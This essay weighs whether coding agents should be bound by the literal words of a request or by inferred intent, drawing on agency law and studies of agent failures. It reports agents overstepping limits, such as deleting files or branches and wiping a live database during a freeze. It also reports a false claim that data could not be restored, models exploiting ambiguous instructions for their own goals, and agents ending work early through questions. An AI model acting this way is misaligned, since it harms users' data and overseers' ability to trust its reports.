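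User complaints show some of the cases where an agent should have asked. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. The agent misread the developer's intent in 27% of them. In 44% of those cases, or about 12% of all episodes, the instruction left out something important and the agent filled the gap with a plausible guess. For example, a developer asked for "pagination", meaning pages to click through, and the agent built a page that loaded more items as the user scrolled.

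These figures leave out wrong guesses that a developer fixed without comment and guesses that turned out right. The causes are also uncertain, because the language model that assigned them agreed with the experts' labels only 72% of the time. Some developers had the opposite complaint, that the agent kept asking for confirmation after they had told it to stop.

Some people who leave details out of a request don't want the agent to ask about them. *SWE-chat* (2026), another study of real coding sessions, identifies "vague requesters", who specify little and leave decisions to the agent. It also describes users who change their goal partway through, which the simulated users never did. A language model rated 87.5% of the sessions as largely successful, so agents probably often do well enough with what users tell them.

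A question can also be a way to finish early. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a project in which a person worked with coding agents to speed up programs for graphics chips. Claude Code asked the person 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to stop or accept the work as it stood. The person kept pushing for more. This is a single project, but it shows why frequent questions don't establish that an agent is trying to find out what the user wants.

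## When the literal words should prevail

When the user has gone home or doesn't want interruptions, an agent may have to decide using only the request and its own estimate of what the user meant. Under one rule for such cases, a *literal limit*, the agent may use its judgment about anything it can undo, but it may take an irreversible action only if the user's words specifically describe it.

Unlike a lexical grounding check, this limit applies only to irreversible actions and goes by what the words mean, so "get rid of the server's copies too" permits the deletion without containing "delete". The words must describe the particular action, not just cover it literally, because a limit that accepted a phrase as general as "clean up old branches" would stop very little. Auto mode requires the same specificity before a request can lift one of its blocks.

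The argument for the limit has three premises:

1. The words are the only evidence of permission that the user, the agent and a checker can all inspect.
2. An intent that the agent infers may be wrong, and may be wrong in a way that suits the agent.
3. Some errors can't be undone.

The conclusion is that an irreversible action needs permission found in the words.

### Words that everyone can read

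Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and objects when it deletes branches on the server. The user, the agent's maker and a colleague can all reread the request and see that it doesn't mention the server, but none of them can check the agent's judgment that the user probably meant to include it.

But people can disagree about what a sentence means. An English court once held that "a thousand" rabbits in a lease meant twelve hundred. If a number is open to dispute, so is "old". A defender of the limit can concede this, because words that rule out some claims are better evidence than a private guess, even if they don't settle every dispute.

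The premise also fails if the agent no longer has the user's words. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 28 of them, the agent had lost an instruction when the software condensed a long session. A checker with its own copy of the user's messages would still have the instruction.

### Readings that suit the agent

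Agents misread vague requests for ordinary reasons, but they can also choose a wrong reading because it suits them. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin gave language models a goal and an ambiguous instruction that conflicted with it. In one scenario, a user asks for some gold rings from a model whose goal is to keep as many as possible. The model can hand over a single ring by reading "some" as one. The stronger models noticed such ambiguities and used them to serve their own goals.

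The researchers supplied the conflicting goal of keeping rings, which a coding agent doesn't have. But a coding agent usually has the goal of finishing its task, which may be why the smart-lock agent took "every week" to mean permanent access.

The experiment complicates the case for the literal limit, though, because the model used a literal reading as its excuse. An agent can evidently excuse its actions as easily with the wording of a request as with a guess about intent.

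The literal wording should set the limit for permissions alone, because requiring a permission to describe an action specifically only narrows what the agent may do. With demands and prohibitions, a literal reading can let the agent do less than the user wanted or do something the prohibition doesn't quite cover. For example, an agent forbidden to delete the server's branches shouldn't overwrite them with empty ones on the grounds that this isn't deletion.

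### Losses that last

Of the 290 reports, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated way to cause it. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% were unrecoverable (23% total losses and 17% partial), and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

People are more likely to write publicly about a disaster than about a file they restored in a minute. Lasting damage is rare in ordinary work. Across 20,574 coding sessions, Tang and colleagues found hard-to-reverse damage in only 11 of the 16,118 developer complaints.

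A critic could say that such rare events don't justify a special rule, especially since engineers can make more actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. Of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes were still waiting for the user's review.

If few actions are irreversible, the literal limit will seldom interrupt anyone. A better undo function makes interruptions rarer still, but some actions, such as sending an email or leaking a password to a stranger, can never be undone.

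Doing nothing can also be irreversible, and this objection is harder to answer. Suppose a user asks an agent to monitor a job overnight, and the job is about to fill a disk that the whole department shares. The agent can save everyone else's results only by stopping the job, which would lose the user's. The user's words permit only monitoring, so the limit probably gives the wrong answer. Users can avoid this only by saying beforehand what the agent may do in an emergency.

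### From the premises to the rule

Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because the words can be wrong too. The user who typed "delete report-v3.docx" by mistake gave specific permission to delete a week's work. A command can also fail to do what the words describe. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home folder, because "~" is also the system's shorthand for that folder. Even a user who had asked for the file to be deleted by name would not have permitted that. An irreversible action may need explicit permission, but that permission isn't sufficient.

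It is also unclear at first what the limit adds to an ordinary comparison of expected losses. When there was a 1% chance that the user wanted to keep the server's branches, and restoring them took an hour, that comparison favored deleting them without asking. If a mistake would instead destroy 40 hours of work, acting at the same odds would lose 24 minutes on average, so the agent should ask even without the limit.

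The literal limit matters when the agent is overconfident, because the limit doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of the risk. An agent that puts the chance of a mistake at 1 in 10,000 expects to lose 0.24 minutes in the second case, so it goes ahead. If the real chance is 1 in 100, the agent can't detect the error from its calculation.

UT Austin's lecture *Authorization you build* recommends stricter rules. An agent may read files and make reversible local edits automatically, but it needs a person to approve the exact effect before it sends an email or publishes grades. Deleting data requires two people's approval or an emergency procedure. Each approval must specify targets, values and timing rather than a goal. In the lecture's example, an approval expires after 15 minutes or as soon as any detail changes.

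Under this scheme the user doesn't have to foresee everything in the original request. The agent later writes the precise description, and the user approves it. The protection depends on users reading what they approve, which the testers in Anthropic's experiment often failed to do.

### The housekeeper and the soup meat

The best-known case against relying on words alone comes from Francis Lieber, a German-American jurist, in *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (1839). A housekeeper gives a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". According to Lieber, the servant has to work out that he should:

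1. go now, or as soon as he has finished his other work
2. treat the money as payment for the meat, not as a present
3. buy the kind of meat the household normally uses for soup
4. get the best he can for a fair price
5. go to the family's usual butcher, or at least somewhere convenient
6. bring back the change
7. bring the meat home in good faith, adding nothing unpleasant or harmful
8. fetch it for the family and not for himself

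If the housekeeper had said all this, each item would have needed further explanation, and so on without end. Lieber concludes that every speaker must at some point rely on common sense and good faith.

A later editor of the book added an example of what happens otherwise. After a steamboat's boiler exploded on the Thames in 1838, a coroner's jury used one very long sentence to describe how a fireman had died. The sentence mentioned the half bushel of burning cinders, but a court still found the description defective, partly because it didn't give the time of the explosion.

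Judges still quote the soup meat passage, as Richard Posner did in a 2013 ruling. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, points out that the passage doesn't settle how far judges should look beyond a text, because those who put the text first also read it in context.

Lieber's example does show that a literal limit can't be based on words alone. Money spent at a butcher's is hard to get back, and the word "fetch" doesn't explicitly permit buying. The coins handed to the servant give that permission. For an agent, the equivalent might be a user who opens the server's branch list, selects twelve branches and types "remove these".

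Four of the eight items also restrict the servant. The housekeeper never said to bring back the change, so a servant who followed only her words could keep it. Reading for intent therefore limits an agent as well as empowering it, and a designer who told it to ignore intent would lose both effects.

But Lieber's servant can do little damage by guessing wrong about the cut of meat, since the family only gets a worse soup. The literal wording is needed to limit more harmful actions, such as slaughtering the family's cow because the butcher's is closed. Lieber's servant also knows the household's habits, while an agent new to a project lacks that kind of knowledge.

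### A reasonable reading in the law of agency

The law has long dealt with people who act for others on incomplete instructions. The standard summary of this law in the United States is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. It calls the person who gives the instructions the *principal*.

Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces section 2.02, which allows an agent to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and what is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean in context.

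Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may therefore buy fuel at the principal's expense. An auctioneer may accept bids, and an agent hired to buy first-edition gaming books may sign a contract for them. But if the seller is the principal's childhood bully and adds a clause requiring arbitration of any claims about the bullying, the agent has no authority to agree to it.

An agent's authority depends on the circumstances, as two 2018 cases show. In one, described by Open Casebook, a lawyer who handled a client's taxes and estate signed a hospital admission form containing an arbitration agreement. The court held that he lacked the authority. Planning an estate doesn't involve admitting anyone to hospital. In the other, the court held that homeowners were bound by contract terms, including an arbitration clause, printed on the packages of shingles their roofers had opened.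 Roofers can't install shingles without opening the package, and American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) notes that the court relied on the Restatement's commentary about necessary and incidental acts.

The law still gives clear words priority. Section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires an agent to stay within its authority and comply with all lawful instructions. In *The Rights And Obligations Of Principal And Agent As To Each Other*, part of an older treatise on contracts, Parsons writes that an agent must follow instructions "in every point". The duty depends on what the parties intended only if the instructions are missing, unclear or incomplete.

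Under section 3.09, authority also ends, even if no one has withdrawn it, once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. For example, if a user gives permission on Monday to delete a branch and a colleague starts working from it on Wednesday, the permission may have lapsed even though the wording of the request hasn't changed.

For "clean up old branches", the legal test and the literal limit will often give the same result, because a reasonable person who knew that colleagues used the server's branches would hesitate to delete them. The results differ if the team routinely clears merged branches off the server. Under the legal test, the request would then probably imply permission, while under the literal limit the agent would have to ask.

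Riedl and Desai observe in *AI Agents and the Law* that both law and computer science recognize the problem of underspecified instructions. But the legal solution relies on things an AI agent lacks. A human agent owes the principal loyalty and can be sued, and so has a reason to be careful. If an AI agent's reading was unreasonable, a court may eventually make a company pay, but the agent itself loses nothing. This is a good reason to allow it less room for interpretation than a person when the damage would be permanent, but not to stop it from making a routine purchase such as fuel.

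### Following the words to defeat the purpose

In 1917, Russian officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block a march of mill workers. The Cossacks did exactly what the officers said by lining up their horses across the road, then sat still while the marchers ducked underneath. The psychology paper *Loopholes* uses the story to introduce intentional misunderstanding, in which people follow an instruction's words to avoid doing what the speaker wanted.

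Children also use loopholes. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, surveyed 260 parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. Parents reported that 45% of the children used loopholes and another 15% had done so in the past. The behavior typically began at age 5 or 6 and was most common at 7 or 8. One child, told to do some reading, read a single sentence. Another, told to stop jumping on "that couch", moved to a different couch.

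The researchers then tested how people judge such behavior. They wrote nine stories based on the parents' examples, each with three endings in which the child obeyed, refused or found a loophole. In one loophole ending, a child told to put the tablet down laid it on the table and kept watching. Fifty-five adults each read nine scenarios, three with each ending, and rated them from 0 to 3. They rated loopholes 0.65 points lower than refusals for how much trouble the child would be in, 0.68 lower for how upset the parent would be, and 0.77 higher for how funny the parent would find it.

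In a pilot, 20 children aged 4 to 10 also expected using a loophole to lead to less trouble than refusing. *Learning Loopholes*, a later set of four studies with 733 participants, supports this finding. In the pilot, the difference was 0.61 points for the younger half and 1.16 for the older half.

The leniency has limits. *Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023) examined loopholes that people use to escape a moral duty. A later version reports an experiment with 360 participants, in which loopholes were less bad than refusal in neutral situations but just as bad in moral ones.

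In *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, a study of how ordinary people assign blame, Garcia, Chen and Gordon distinguish breaking a rule's letter (its wording) from breaking its spirit (its perceived intention). They argue that breaking the spirit determines blame over and above breaking the letter. Someone can break the letter without blame if they respect the spirit, and can be blameworthy for breaking the spirit even if they follow the letter.

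If users judge agents in the same way, they won't accept the wording as an excuse when an agent defeats the purpose of a request. But the studies are about people who know what the speaker wanted and choose to ignore it. An agent that reads a request too literally may have misunderstood it. *Loopholes* makes a similar point, comparing a machine's error to the collapse of a bridge, which doesn't happen because the bridge is lazy.

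The results also don't count against an agent that openly respects the literal limit. Unlike the child with the tablet, who pretends to have obeyed, an agent that writes "I left the server's branches because you didn't mention them" tells the user what it did and why, so the user can correct it with one word.

### When the words forbid something

If a user writes a prohibition such as "don't change anything" and the agent changes something, the wording alone is enough to show what went wrong.

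In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. SaaStr, a company that serves software founders, was using the agent to build an application. On the ninth day of the 11-day project, the agent ran a command that wiped out records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then reported that the records could not be restored, but a restore worked.

A checker that compared the command with the freeze would have had clear grounds to block it. A word search might have missed the command, "npm run db:push", because it contains neither "change" nor "delete". UT Austin blames the setup around the agent, in which the freeze existed only as words that the model could ignore and the same password gave access to both the test database and the live one. A designer who wants a freeze to hold should enforce it in code or take away the agent's password.

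The study by Tang and colleagues suggests that broken instructions are common in everyday work. In the episodes where a developer objected, the agent had:

- broken a constraint the developer had stated in 38%
- misread the developer's intent in 27%
- gone beyond the request on its own initiative in 10%

These are shares of episodes, not sessions, and they overlap because about 30% of episodes had more than one label. Of the episodes with overreach, 39% also involved misread intent, so the second and third groups together cover about 33% of episodes, which is still fewer than the first group covers.

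The study also counted only objections that developers typed into the conversation. Developers are probably more likely to object to a broken rule than to a small coding error they can fix themselves, so the 38% may overstate broken rules' share of all failures.

In 74% of the episodes with a broken constraint, the researchers blamed a failure to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received. A better method of inferring intent would not have helped with those. However, this category overlaps with failures to understand intent. In the paper's main example, a developer wants users to log in without passwords, and the agent's changes destroy the existing user accounts. The researchers write that the agent should have *inferred* the constraint once the loss became visible.

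Broken instructions were more common in agents that people ran from a command line (49% of episodes) than in those built into a code editor (32%). The share of broken instructions also grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while complaints overall became less frequent. In most of the 11 cases of hard-to-reverse damage, the agent crossed an explicit limit, such as by publishing a release without the required confirmation. The number of cases is small, and the model's severity grades matched those of experts only 64% of the time.

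One of the overreach cases shows when the literal words should prevail. A developer asked, "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent assumed that landscape was a mistake and changed the slides' proportions, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. A literal reading would have produced an explanation and no edit. However, a literal reading would have failed the developer who typed "could we paginate?" and wanted pagination, because it would have produced only a "yes".

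The reports of file damage show the opposite proportions. Zhong and colleagues attributed 130 of the 290 reports to actions that didn't match what the user wanted, including 76 with the wrong goal and 50 with the wrong scope. Only 56 involved instructions that the agent didn't follow. In one case, a user asked an agent to archive some files and it deleted them. These categories overlap too. When a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, it deleted all the project's code. The researchers classed this as wrong scope, but the agent also failed to follow the literal instruction, which said "only".

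Tang and colleagues counted every kind of complaint, while Zhong and colleagues looked for harm to files, often of a kind that no user would think to forbid. Stating limits helps a great deal when users can foresee the danger, but few people would add "and don't erase my home folder" to a request. This favors requiring permission for destructive actions over allowing them unless the user has prohibited them.

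The file reports can't show how often following the literal words causes harm, because the researchers left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action, including any where the user typed "v3" but meant "v2".

### Guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation. Within boundaries that OpenAI sets, it treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. The wording of a request is therefore usually the best evidence of what the user wants, but it is not a separate standard that the model must satisfy.

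Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, attend to underlying goals and unstated standards, and stay within the scope of what people have asked and authorized it to do. Two passages come close to the premises for treating the literal words as a limit. In one, Anthropic warns Claude against reasoning its way to a conclusion that would let it finish some version of a task, and tells it to take particular care before deciding that a boundary doesn't apply. In the other, Anthropic advises that pausing for confirmation is generally most worthwhile just before a destructive action.

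Anthropic's checker is stricter than this, since a sensible reading of the user's goal isn't enough to lift one of auto mode's soft blocks. The company asks the agent to interpret requests with judgment, but has a second model apply a nearly literal limit to the actions most likely to do damage.
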